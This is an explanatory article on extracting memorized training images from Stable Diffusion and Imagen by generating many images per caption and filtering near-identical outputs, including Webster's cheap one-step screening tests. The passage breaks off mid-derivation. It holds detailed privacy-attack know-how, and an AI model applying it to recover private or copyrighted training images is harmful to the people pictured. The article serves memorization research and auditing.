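# Generate-and-filter extraction of training images from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

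## What the attack tests and the ideas it relies on

Generate-and-filter extraction tests whether an image generator can reproduce images from its training data. An investigator sends the generator the same prompt many times and looks for nearly identical images among the results. Repeated runs of the same prompt usually produce different images, so close agreement suggests that the generator is reproducing a particular training image.

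Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) devised the method in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* and tested it on Stable Diffusion and Imagen. They generated 175 million images with Stable Diffusion and found about a hundred near-copies of training images. The first version of the paper, released in January 2023, presented the procedure simply as an attack. In the conference version that August, they added that they regard it mainly as a way to measure how much a model leaks when prompted with captions from its own training set, whether or not an outsider could turn that into a practical attack.

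### How a diffusion model produces a picture

Stable Diffusion and Imagen are both diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The standard method comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020).

Each training step takes a clean image $x$ from the training set, picks a time step $t$ at random (Ho and colleagues used 1,000 of them), draws Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ of the same size as the image, and blends the two. For small $t$ the blend is nearly all picture. At the last time step it is nearly all noise. The network, written $f_\theta$, receives the blend and the value of $t$ and has to predict the noise. In the notation of Carlini and colleagues, the loss is

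$$L(x,t,\varepsilon;f_\theta)=\left\lVert \varepsilon-f_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon,\;t\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

where $a_t$ falls from 1 to 0 as $t$ grows. This is just the squared gap between the noise that went in and the noise that the network predicted, and training lowers its average over all images, time steps and draws of noise.

Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the picture, because subtracting the right noise from the blend leaves $x$, up to a scale factor. The objective therefore directly rewards recovering training images. Carlini and colleagues contrast this with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator. In a GAN, the network that generates images never receives a training image and gets only feedback from a second network that tries to tell its output from real pictures. General knowledge of how faces look and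 knowledge of one photograph of one face both lower the diffusion loss, which doesn't distinguish between them.

Generation runs the process backwards. The sampler begins with an array of pure noise, the network estimates the noise in it, and the sampler subtracts part of the estimated noise. In Ho and colleagues' version, the sampler then adds a little fresh noise before the next time step. The seed, a random number, fixes the starting noise, so one prompt gives different images with different seeds.

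A separate network called a text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, which the denoising network uses at every step. At the first step the array contains no picture, so only the prompt and the seed can steer the result. Most text-to-image systems strengthen the prompt's influence with a technique called classifier-free guidance. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reports that Imagen depends critically on this technique. During training, the developers blank out the text for about 10 percent of examples so that the network can predict noise with or without a prompt. During generation, the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two predictions.

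### The two generators

Stable Diffusion v1.4 was the obvious first target in 2023 because anyone could download both the model and the list of its training images. Carlini and colleagues report that it has 890 million parameters and was trained on 160 million images. The images came from LAION, a public collection of web images and captions. The developers describe the system in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which covers the versions up to v1.4. To save computation, an autoencoder first compresses each 512 × 512 image into a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each point. Noise is added and removed on that grid, and the autoencoder then expands the result into pixels. Because the compression loses detail, even a model that reproduced the compressed version of a picture exactly would return slightly different pixels, so an auditor has to allow for some distance between copy and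 original.

According to the card, Stable Diffusion's developers took no extra steps to remove duplicates from the training data. They report "some degree of memorization" for images that occur more than once, but give neither a count of the copies nor a procedure for finding them. The card also lists earlier versions from which v1.4 was developed, the first of which was trained at low resolution on LAION's English-language collection of some two billion images. The 160 million images therefore can't include every image that shaped the final weights, and an auditor who looks for duplicates only among them may miss some.

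Imagen came from Google Research, and Saharia and colleagues released neither its code nor a public demo. They cited the risk of misuse and the unfiltered content of web-scraped training data. A base model with 2 billion parameters draws a picture of only 64 × 64 pixels, and two more diffusion models, with 600 million and 400 million parameters, enlarge it to 256 × 256 and then 1024 × 1024. The training data comprised about 460 million image-text pairs from Google's internal datasets and about 400 million from LAION. With 2.5 million training steps of 2,048 images each, an average pair would have come up about six times, and a picture with a hundred duplicates about six hundred times. (Carlini and colleagues describe Imagen's dataset as smaller than Stable Diffusion's. On the published counts that holds only if one includes the two-billion-image collection from Stable Diffusion's early training.)

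Most of the team that devised the attack worked at Google, which let them query Imagen. Outsiders can repeat the Stable Diffusion experiment but cannot check the Imagen result.

### What researchers expected

Saharia and colleagues reported that they "do not find over-fitting to be an issue" and thought that longer training might improve Imagen further. A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data, and many researchers took the absence of overfitting as a sign that a model would not leak its training data. Others saw generated images as a way to share data without exposing anyone. Jahanian, Puig and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Generative Models as a Data Source for Multiview Representation Learning* that synthetic data avoids some concerns about privacy and usage rights, although they experimented only with GANs. *Medical Diffusion* (2022), a paper on generating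 MRI and CT scans with diffusion models, suggests that synthetic images may play a crucial role in privacy-preserving AI.

The remark about overfitting and the later extraction results can both be true, because overfitting is measured as an average over the whole training set. A model can have nearly the same average loss on training data and new data while still reproducing a few hundred training examples.

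Diffusion models can also memorize medical scans, which weakens the hope that synthetic images would protect patient privacy. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on CT, MRI and X-ray images, using the design from *Medical Diffusion* among others. On average, they classed 37 percent of the training images as memorized and 69 percent of the synthetic images as copies. On heart CT scans, with 242 training volumes, the *Medical Diffusion* design produced 92 percent copies. These results call for some caution because the training sets were tiny compared with LAION (the largest had 10,000 images) and the detector also counted flipped or rotated versions as copies. At the detector's threshold, about 5 percent of training images would count as matched even against held-out real scans, but the 37 percent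 classed as memorized is well above that rate. Researchers now plan for the problem, and *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) requires that synthetic scans not reproduce individual training samples.

### The precedent in language models

The two-step design came from work on language models. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) attacked OpenAI's GPT-2. Its training loss was only about 10 percent below its test loss, so by the usual reasoning it should have leaked very little training data. The researchers first generated 200,000 text samples with each of three sampling methods, then tried to identify the samples that came from the training data.

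Their first filter chose the text to which GPT-2 gave the highest probability. It worked badly because GPT-2 also gave high probability to dull text, such as one phrase repeated many times. The better filters chose passages whose probability under GPT-2 was unexpectedly high compared with a second measure, such as one from a smaller model or an ordinary file-compression program. When the team prompted GPT-2 with snippets of web text, 39 of 100 candidates chosen by raw probability were memorized, against 67 of 100 chosen using the compression program. Across all combinations of sampling method and filter, they checked 1,800 candidates and, with OpenAI's help in searching the original data, confirmed 604 distinct training passages.

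The image attack keeps both steps but changes how the filter works. Someone who can only send prompts and receive images cannot see probabilities, so the filter instead checks how closely images generated from different seeds match.

### Defining an extracted image

For text, a copy is a word-for-word match. High-resolution images almost never match pixel for pixel, so Carlini and colleagues adapted the definition. An image $x$ is *extractable* from a model if there is an efficient procedure, not given $x$, that returns an image $\hat{x}$ with $\ell(x,\hat{x})\le\delta$. Here $\ell$ is some measure of distance between images and $\delta$ is the largest distance at which two images still count as the same. Their usual choice for $\ell$ is the l2 distance, the root-mean-square difference between the pixels,

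$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values and the result runs from 0 to 1. For Stable Diffusion they set $\delta$ at 0.15. To give a sense of scale, saving a picture as a JPEG of middling quality moves it by about 0.02. Their best-known example, a portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, came back from the model at a distance of 0.031.

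The procedure must not receive $x$, because someone with $x$ and full access to a generator can search for numerical inputs that make it output almost any chosen picture, including pictures that were never in the training set. Reproducing $x$ this way is not evidence of memorization. A short text prompt contains far too little information to encode a photograph.

The condition still allows the procedure to use the caption. The formal definition gives the procedure only the model, but the experiments also give it captions from the training set, which the researchers chose by comparing the training images with one another. For language models, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) later distinguished extractable memorization, which an adversary can find without the training set, from discoverable memorization, which can be found by prompting a model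 with its own training data. The image attack falls between the two, since it uses the text from each training pair to try to extract the image.

A second definition takes account of duplicates. An image is *(k, ℓ, δ)-eidetically memorized* if it is extractable and at most $k$ images in the training set, including the image itself, lie within distance $\delta$ of it. A picture with no duplicates therefore has $k=1$. The term comes from the GPT-2 study, where $k$ was the number of training documents containing a given string. Text researchers still use it that way. For example, *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) works with passages that each occur once in the training data. For images, $k$ has to count near-duplicates, because two files of the same picture may differ in size or compression. Low values of $k$ are more worrying, since a model might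 be expected to reproduce a logo with thousands of copies on the web, but not a private photograph that appears once. High values can still be a problem if the picture is under copyright.

These definitions exclude much that people might call copying. When Carlini and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognizable portrait. The portrait does not count as memorized, because even the nearest training images were more than 0.3 away. The team acknowledge that such portraits can also harm privacy, and they call their definition intentionally conservative. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) used a broader definition in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery*. They looked for objects and backgrounds that Stable Diffusion had carried over from training images, including matches that were obvious to the eye but not exact in the pixels. A count under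 one definition is a poor guide to the count under the other. Whether either kind of memorization means that a model "contains" its training data is legally disputed.

### Extraction and its weaker relatives

Extraction is the most demanding of three attacks an adversary might try, because the adversary starts without the image and must recover it. In reconstruction, the adversary already has part of a training image and wants the rest. Carlini and colleagues tested this by masking the left half of a picture, having a model fill the gap 5,000 times, and keeping the best-scoring attempts. These were closer to the original when the picture had been in the training set. Membership inference is the least demanding, because the adversary has the complete image and wants to know only whether the model was trained on it.

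Membership inference can identify far more training images than extraction can recover. Carlini and colleagues trained small diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny pictures, and extracted about 2.5 percent of the images. Membership inference on such models identified about 70 percent of the training images while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. Membership inference results do not carry over easily to large systems. Dubinski (2024), in *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*, found that performance on Stable Diffusion dropped drastically under a fairer test. Failure to extract an image also does not show that it was absent from the training data.

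Confusingly, Carlini and colleagues also call the filter in their extraction attack "membership inference", because it has to determine whether a picture came from the training set. The filter tests pictures that the model has just generated, and the investigator does not need to have any of the originals.

An adversary's options also depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, the adversary can send prompts and receive images but cannot control the seed. White-box access lets the adversary run and inspect the model's internals, and so add noise to any image, feed it in and measure the loss. The CIFAR-10 membership tests needed white-box access. The extraction attack on Stable Diffusion needs only black-box access, but it assumes that the adversary knows some training captions.

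The procedure has four stages. The investigator first chooses captions, favouring those of heavily duplicated training images. Each caption then serves as a prompt for generating many images (500 in the original study). A filter flags the captions whose images are too similar across seeds. Finally, the investigator compares the flagged images with the training images to confirm that they are copies.

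## Choosing the captions, and what the attacker must already know

An image is unlikely to turn up unless the investigator prompts the model with its caption, so the choice of captions limits which images the attack can find. Trying every caption is impractical, because generating 500 images for each of Stable Diffusion's 160 million captions would produce 80 billion images. Carlini and colleagues instead used duplication to guess in advance which training images the model had memorized, since earlier work had shown that language models are far more likely to memorize text that recurs in their training data.

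### Finding the duplicated images

The search that needs the least computing power looks for identical files. A program computes a short fingerprint of each file, such as an MD5 hash, and treats files with the same fingerprint as copies. Carlini and colleagues decided against this because it would miss too many near-duplicates. Later counts give an idea of how many. *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (Webster, Simon and colleagues, 2023) found roughly 700 million duplicates among LAION's two billion images with English captions. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) reports that about 500 million of them are identical files. An auditor with little computing power could reasonably start with the identical files.

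Ideally, the search would measure the l2 distance between every pair of images. But 160 million images form about 13 quadrillion pairs, and each image of 512 × 512 pixels in three colours consists of 786,432 numbers. Carlini and colleagues therefore compared CLIP embeddings instead. CLIP is a neural network trained on captioned images to place a picture and a matching text close together, and the version they used describes each picture with only 512 numbers. That makes each comparison over 1,500 times cheaper. They measured the closeness of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by cosine similarity,

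$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Pairs with a "high" similarity counted as near-duplicates. The paper gives no cut-off, so anyone repeating the search has to choose one. The captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images then became the prompts.

CLIP embeddings reflect what a picture shows more than its exact pixels, so two different photographs of the same armchair may register as near-duplicates. A false duplicate wastes 500 queries but can't inflate the final count, which depends on comparing pixels. Missing a real duplicate is worse because the model may never receive its caption.

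Webster and colleagues showed that the search can be done without a large company's computers. They compressed each embedding to a few bytes, sorted the embeddings into 65,536 clusters and looked for each image's neighbours only in the nearest clusters. One version took several days on a machine with 32 GB of memory and flagged 682 million duplicates. The team estimate that 91 percent of these are correct, but they checked them against the uncompressed CLIP embeddings rather than the pixels. They also expect to have missed some duplicates. Unlike the original search, theirs covers the whole English-language collection, including the images from Stable Diffusion's early training.

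### What the attack demands

The attacker must have real training captions, know which ones belong to duplicated images, and be able to query the model 500 times per caption. Black-box access is enough, so the attacker doesn't need the model's weights or control over the seeds. Carlini and colleagues stress that their procedure takes only captions as input, and that they used the training images only to check the results.

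That is true of generating and filtering, but the choice of captions did depend on the images, since the embeddings had to come from them. For LAION this mattered little. The non-profit that compiled the collection, also called LAION, had published CLIP embeddings of the images alongside the captions, and Webster and colleagues worked from those. A private dataset would offer an outsider no such help. Carlini and colleagues treat knowledge of the captions as a worst-case assumption. They point out that in some sensitive settings, such as annotated medical images, captions may follow a format that an outsider could guess. Even a correct guess would not tell the outsider which images have duplicates. (Other researchers have since devised attacks that use no training captions.)

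In early 2023 anyone with enough computing power could meet these requirements for Stable Diffusion, because the model, the captions and the embeddings were all public. Finding just a few examples took very few resources. Webster and colleagues picked 100 of the most duplicated images, generated nine images from each caption, inspected the results by eye and found several previously unreported copies. For one German caption about Sylvester Stallone, Stable Diffusion generated the same picture regardless of the seed.

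Outsiders could not access Imagen, and even with access they would have lacked the captions from Google's internal data. A developer auditing its own model has the captions, the images and the model, so the attack's assumptions are realistic for such an audit.

### What remains of LAION's data

LAION no longer offers the original collection. On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the full collection of 5.8 billion image-text pairs, contained 1,008 links to confirmed or likely child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset at once. In August 2024, it released a cleaned replacement, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs, all from the original (LAION, 2024). The "research" version leaves out about 1 percent of the original entries. The stricter "research-safe" version leaves out about 3 percent, including most of the sexually explicit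 material. On the hosting site Hugging Face, the notice *Access to this dataset has been disabled* replaces one copy of the original and directs users to the cleaned version.

An auditor in 2026 can therefore still get nearly all of the captions. LAION offers the stricter English-language version as a 467 GB download to anyone who logs in to Hugging Face and agrees to share contact details. The small share of entries that LAION removed includes some of the most sensitive ones, such as links that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly exposing private information about children. An audit based on the new version cannot test whether a model memorized the images at those links.

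The images are harder to get, because LAION distributes only links to them, and links stop working over time. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) used a download of LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller collection, that contained only 377 million of the 400 million images. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says that a large portion of LAION-5B's image links are no longer available. For DataComp, another large web collection, *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that 76.1 percent of the links tried still returned a file. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), also on DataComp, notes that captions remain available after the linked images are gone.

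Dead links don't prevent anyone from running the attack, but they make it harder to confirm a copy. They should matter least for heavily duplicated pictures, since one working link among hundreds is enough. A picture whose only link is dead may be lost for good, and privacy auditors would most want to confirm copies of pictures with a single link.

The remaining data may also face legal trouble. dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026) reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up a photographer's case about copyright in the making of AI datasets in September 2026. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) lists the disputed dataset at 5.85 billion pairs, which matches LAION-5B, and gives the decision date as 17 December 2026.

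### Choosing unusual images instead

Memorizing unduplicated images is the greater privacy risk, so Carlini and colleagues also tried a selection method that ignores duplication. Earlier research had suggested that a model can protect most of its training data and still expose a small set of outliers, or examples unlike the rest. The established way to find outliers is to train hundreds of models on different subsets of the data and measure each example's influence. This is too expensive for large diffusion models, which cost millions of dollars to train even once.

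The team's cheap substitute was to give each image $x$ a score,

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{y\in N(x)} d\big(\phi(x),\phi(y)\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the CLIP embedding, $d$ is the distance between two embeddings and $N(x)$ contains the 1,000 training images nearest to $x$. A high score means that the training set contains little that resembles the image. An image with more than 1,000 near-duplicates would score close to zero, so this method tends to search the opposite end of the dataset from the duplicate search.

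Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 highest-scoring images, none of which had duplicates in the training set. Stable Diffusion reproduced none, even when the team tried the 10,000 highest-scoring images. They attributed the difference to Imagen's larger capacity and longer training on what they describe as a smaller dataset.

The three Imagen images show that a model can memorize a picture that appears only once in its training data. There is little evidence on whether outliers are more exposed than ordinary images. Carlini and colleagues write that extraction from Imagen succeeded "orders of magnitude more often" for outliers, but they report no trial with ordinary unduplicated images for comparison. They did compare the two groups on CIFAR-10, but with membership inference instead of extraction. The attack succeeded for 95.6 percent of outliers and 94.1 percent of inliers (images with a very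 close neighbour), a small but statistically significant difference.

The 10,000 attempts to extract outliers from Stable Diffusion produced no copies. This shows that extractable outliers are rare in that model, but it's weak evidence that they are rarer than extractable images among the most duplicated ones. The 350,000 most duplicated images yielded about a hundred copies, or roughly three per 10,000 captions. If outliers were as easy to extract, 10,000 attempts would still produce no copies about one time in twenty.

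### Why most duplicated captions fail

Duplication alone is a poor predictor of copying, since the attack found no copy for more than 99.9 percent of the captions in the main experiment. Even among the most duplicated images, Webster and colleagues found some that Stable Diffusion copied only loosely or not at all.

Some of the difference seems to come from the images or their place in the dataset. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues extracted 1,280 images from diffusion models and 361 from a GAN. The two sets shared 244 images, compared with about 10 expected by chance. None of those models took text prompts, so captions cannot explain the overlap.

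In a text-to-image model, the caption matters as well. Webster started from the 2 million most duplicated images in LAION and checked how often the images in each group of duplicates shared a caption. Groups that the model copied exactly shared captions more often than groups chosen at random from the same 2 million. A plausible explanation is that repeating an image with the same caption strengthens the link between them, while varied captions leave no single prompt that leads back to the image. Webster did not match the two sets for number of duplicates, so part of the difference may arise because the copied groups were larger.

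This suggests that an auditor should rank captions by how often each appears with the same image, not by image duplicates alone. Someone with only the captions could count how often each one repeats as a rough substitute, but stock phrases attached to unrelated pictures would also rank highly.

Ranking by duplicates also works badly for template copies, which reproduce a training image except for a region that varies. Webster's examples include shop pictures of a furnished room in which only the carpet colour changes. Each version has few near-duplicates under a strict cut-off, even though most of the picture recurs many times. Webster still found 45 template copies in Stable Diffusion v1, compared with 71 exact copies. He suggests that a looser definition of a duplicate may be needed to catch the training images behind template copies.

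Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, argue that the text contributes to copying about as much as duplication does. In their experiments, copying was common in models that take prompts and often absent in unconditional models, which take none. The CIFAR-10 results show that training images can be extracted without a prompt, at least when the training set is small.

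### How a caption brings back an image

Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, trace part of the text's influence to an unintended effect of how Stable Diffusion v1.4 pads captions. The model uses CLIP's text encoder, which always processes a sequence of 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). A marker shows where the caption ends, and in v1.4 copies of that marker fill the remaining places. CLIP's training directly optimizes only the embedding at the original marker, which comes to summarize the whole caption. A caption of 20 tokens therefore reaches the image network along with more than 50 near-identical summaries of itself.

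To see which embeddings matter, Kim and No collected 458 captions known to trigger exact copies and blanked out parts of the encoded text. They compared the new images with the model's usual output using SSCD, a neural similarity measure trained to detect copies. They treat scores above 0.5 as a match. Blanking out the filler reduced the average score to 0.07, so the copies disappeared. Blanking out only the true end marker left it at 0.95. Blanking out the embeddings of the caption's own words reduced it to 0.42, but the images kept much of their original structure.

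This is good evidence about how the model retrieves an exact copy, but it doesn't explain why one caption works and thousands of others fail, because every short caption gets the same kind of filler. Kim and No also point out that all the memorized prompts in two published lists have fewer than 40 tokens. But they don't compare these lengths with those of captions that fail, and LAION's captions may simply tend to be short, so this is weak evidence for favouring short captions.

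Template copies appear to behave differently. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports that reducing the image network's attention to the end marker (the weight it gives that part of the text) helped prevent exact copies but was counterproductive for template copies. Kim and No chose captions that reproduce a single training image, so their explanation may not extend to templates.

Using known triggers instead of selecting captions can be unreliable. Many researchers test their methods on 500 candidate prompts that Webster published for Stable Diffusion v1.4. Kim and No found that some of these work only with particular seeds, while others produce badly degraded images or match a different training image from the intended one. Webster labels only 86 of the 500 as producing an exact copy of the caption's own image.

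### Typical images or unusual ones

In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) directly challenge the idea that models memorize outliers first. They trained diffusion models on 20,000 distinct artificial strings. They built the strings from layers of rules, applying some rules more often than others, so they could calculate how typical each string was. At intervals during training, they generated 100,000 strings and noted when each training string first appeared. The typical ones appeared earlier. Duplication of whole strings cannot explain this, since there was none, but typical strings share many of their parts with others, so the model sees those parts repeatedly.

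The team found the same order with photographs. They trained a model on 10,000 celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset and used 40 labelled attributes, such as baldness or lipstick, to estimate how typical each portrait was. The model reproduced portraits with common combinations of attributes earlier in training than portraits with rare ones. Webster's template copies fit this pattern well, because the same room shown with dozens of different carpets consists almost entirely of common parts.

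These results contradict the general claim that outliers are easier to memorize, but they conflict much less with what Carlini and colleagues observed. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues measured when a model first reproduces an example during long training on a small dataset, and a model that memorizes rare examples late may still have memorized some of them by the end. They also defined rarity by labelled attributes or known rules, while Carlini and colleagues used distance between CLIP embeddings. The newer experiments did not test extraction by caption. An unusual picture may well have an unusual caption, which could make it easier to extract even if the model memorized it late.

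Imagen memorized three of its 500 strangest training images. It could have memorized a larger share of its ordinary ones, since nobody reports having tested those. An auditor can fill this gap by also testing a random sample of captions from unduplicated images. The sample has to be large, because if the true rate were the 0.6 percent seen among Imagen's outliers, 500 captions would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing no copies.

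## Generating the images and reducing the cost

The attacker sends each chosen caption to the model 500 times, each time with a different seed. The attacker doesn't need to know the seeds, but if a service reused one seed, or returned a stored result for a repeated prompt, every caption would look memorized. Carlini and colleagues generated their 175 million images at Stable Diffusion's usual size of 512 × 512 pixels.

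Generating 500 images per caption matters because the model reproduces some training images only with certain seeds. The filter flags a caption when at least ten of its 500 images are nearly identical. If 4 percent of seeds reproduced the training image, the filter would almost always flag the caption. At 2 percent it would do so slightly more than half the time, and at 1 percent only about 3 percent of the time. With 100 images per caption and the same threshold of ten, the method would miss most captions for which fewer than 10 percent of seeds reproduce the training image.

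Uncompressed, the 175 million images would fill about 138 terabytes. An auditor can avoid storing them all by filtering one caption at a time, since the 500 images for each caption take up less than 400 megabytes.

### Fewer, larger steps

Carlini and colleagues generated images with the model's default sampler, PLMS, which takes fewer but larger steps than the 1,000 used in training. Sampling with all 1,000 steps would run the denoising network 1,000 times per image. They report that using PLMS made generation about ten times faster and reduced the visual quality.

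Large steps cause errors because the right direction changes during the step, but the sampler keeps following the same noise estimate. PLMS corrects for this by combining the current estimate with estimates from earlier steps. As *Pseudo Numerical Methods for Diffusion Models on Manifolds* (2022) explains, some other accurate methods, such as Runge–Kutta, run the network several times per step. PLMS runs it once per step and uses each estimate in four steps, with similar accuracy.

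Carlini and colleagues don't state how many steps they used. Webster says they used 50, which is also the default in the developers' instructions on Hugging Face. But cutting 1,000 steps to 50 would be a twentyfold reduction, and 100 steps would fit the reported speed-up better. Using 100 steps would also double the cost estimates below.

### What 175 million images cost

The original run took 8.75 billion denoising steps, at 50 steps per image. Each step is counted here as one network evaluation, as in Webster, although classifier-free guidance needs two predictions per step.

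Carlini and colleagues give no computing time, but published speeds for NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre chip, allow a rough estimate. *Fast Stable Diffusion with FlashAttention + Diffusers* (Fu, Dao and Ré, 2022) reports 1.04 images per second at 50 steps with optimized code, so 175 million images would take about 47,000 hours on one chip. NVIDIA's benchmark page, *Performance*, lists 9.2 seconds for a batch of four images with 50 PLMS steps, or 2.9 seconds with optimized software, which would mean about 112,000 or 35,000 hours.

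The original run would therefore have taken between 4 and 13 years on a single A100, not counting the time to compare the images. On 256 A100s, the number used to train Stable Diffusion, it would have taken between 6 and 18 days. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* reports that training the v1 models took 150,000 A100 hours, so the attack may have used between a quarter and three-quarters as much computing as training. For Imagen, the team tested only the 1,000 most duplicated captions because of the cost.

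### Copies after a single step

While repeating the attack on a small scale, Webster found that he could screen captions with much less computation by running the sampler for one step instead of 50. Most captions produced a blur, but captions that led to copies often produced a sharp, recognizable version of the training image. In May 2023 he published two tests based on this difference, with code he intended for consumer machines.

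His denoising confidence score measures how much a single step changes the starting noise:

$$\mathrm{DCS}(c)=\left\lVert \sigma_1\varepsilon-D(\sigma_1\varepsilon,c)\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $c$ is the caption, $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\sigma_1$ sets the noise strength for a one-step run. The denoiser $D$ returns an estimate of the clean image. Captions that score above a chosen threshold count as likely to be memorized.

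Expanding the square shows why a memorized caption should score higher. The noise and the estimated image are nearly uncorrelated, so the cross term is small and the score is roughly $\lVert\sigma_1\varepsilon\rVert^2+\lVert D(\sigma_1\varepsilon,c)\rVert^2$. The second term is larger for the sharp, high-contrast image expected from a memorized caption than for a faint blur. The first term depends only on the noise, so an auditor should use the same starting noise for every caption. Otherwise, differences between noise samples could hide the differences between captions.

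Webster calls this a white-box test, although it doesn't require the denoising network's weights. The investigator needs to know the starting noise and, for Stable Diffusion, also needs the encoder that compresses the images.

His edge consistency score is meant for outsiders. It checks whether one-step images from different seeds have edges in the same places:

$$\mathrm{ECS}(c)=\left\lVert\left(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathrm{Edge}\big(\mathrm{Gen}(c,r_j,T{=}1)\big)\right)\ge\gamma\right\rVert_2^2$$

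$\mathrm{Gen}(c,r_j,T{=}1)$ is the image that the model produces from caption $c$ and seed $r_j$ in one step. The edge detector assigns 1 to each pixel where the image changes sharply and 0 to the rest. Averaging over $J$ images gives the share of them that have an edge at each pixel. The threshold $\gamma$ sets how high that share must be for a pixel to count, and the score is the number of pixels that count. Webster used four seeds, so $\gamma$ determines whether an edge must recur in two, three or all four images.

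Blurry images have few edges, and those edges rarely appear in the same place from one image to the next. However, the test sometimes gave high scores to textures and mostly background images that were not copies. It also requires a service that lets users set the number of steps, as Midjourney did, which the original attack does not need.

### How much the shortcut saves

The edge test takes four network evaluations per caption, one for each seed. For the original attack, Webster assumed a conservative 16 steps per image, which gives

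$$\frac{500\times16}{4}=2{,}000$$

times fewer evaluations. With the 50 steps that he believes the original team used, the saving is 6,250-fold. The saving in time is smaller, because Stable Diffusion also has to expand each finished image from its compressed form. The edge test needs 4 images per caption instead of 500, so it saves only a factor of 125 on that part of the work.

Webster considered even four evaluations per caption too many for a search through millions of captions. He therefore started with the captions of the 2 million most duplicated images, computed the denoising confidence score for each, and kept the top 30,000 for the edge test. He then generated 500 full images for each of the most promising remaining captions and applied the original filter.

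The table compares the compute needed for these stages with that of the original run, at 50 steps per full image. The compute for the last stage depends on how many captions the investigator rechecks, so the table uses 500 as an example.

| Stage | Captions | Evaluations per caption | Total evaluations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original attack | 350,000 | 25,000 | 8.75 billion |
| Denoising confidence score | 2,000,000 | 1 | 2 million |
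| Edge consistency score | 30,000 | 4 | 120,000 |
| Original filter on 500 survivors | 500 | 25,000 | 12.5 million |

The three screening stages together take about 14.6 million evaluations, roughly 600 times fewer than the original run, even though they start from almost six times as many captions. The final check accounts for most of these evaluations. Rechecking all 30,000 captions would take 750 million evaluations, about 12 times fewer than the original run.

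The final check is worth the extra computation because it removes many of the edge test's mistakes. A texture may produce matching edges after one step but clearly different images after a full run. Suppose that 1 in 100 candidates is a real copy, and that each test catches every copy but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. One test alone would then give about as many false alarms as copies. If the two tests' errors were independent, about 99 percent of the candidates that passed both would be real copies. Webster's tests won't be fully independent, but he found that adding the original filter made the black-box attack much more precise.

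The result for Stable Diffusion v1 has a catch. Webster describes the edge test as a black-box attack, but the 30,000 captions he gave it had already passed a white-box test that an outsider could not have run. He acknowledges this and argues that the result is still a strong sign of success, because someone picking captions at random from the 30,000 would hit a copy only about 1 percent of the time. That supports the edge test's ability to rank captions, but it doesn't show how well an outsider would do from the start. Without the first score, an outsider would have to request 8 million one-step images and would probably meet many more misleading textures and backgrounds. (Webster describes his test on Stable Diffusion v2 as purely black-box.)

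Webster checked only the highest-scoring captions, so it is also unclear how many copies the shortcut misses. It is most likely to miss captions that reproduce their training image only occasionally. If a caption produced its training image for 2 percent of seeds, the image would appear at least twice among four seeds only about once in 400 attempts. The original attack would catch the same caption about half the time. An auditor who wants to find as many copies as possible should therefore use the one-step scores to decide which captions to test first, then use any remaining computing time for full runs on lower-scoring captions.

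### Why copies appear so early

An ordinary caption fits many images. Because training penalizes squared error, the network's best guess at the first step is a blurry average of those images. If the network has memorized one particular image for a caption, it can predict that image immediately.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, worked out what guidance does to this first guess. They ran 436 of Webster's published prompts through Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 50 seeds for each prompt and 50 steps for each image. Let $x_T$ be the starting noise and $x$ the compressed training image. Without a caption, the network predicts that the input is all noise, so its noise prediction is close to $x_T$. With a memorized caption, the prediction also contains a faint negative of the training image:

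$$\epsilon_{\varnothing}\approx x_T,\qquad \epsilon_c\approx x_T-s\,x,\qquad s\approx\sqrt{\frac{a_T}{1-a_T}}$$

where $a_T$ is the tiny share of image left in the blend at the noisiest time step. Subtracting this predicted noise from the input therefore adds the training image. Guidance combines the two predictions as $(1-g)\,\epsilon_\varnothing+g\,\epsilon_c\approx x_T-g\,s\,x$, where $g$ is the guidance scale. The resulting estimate of the clean image is

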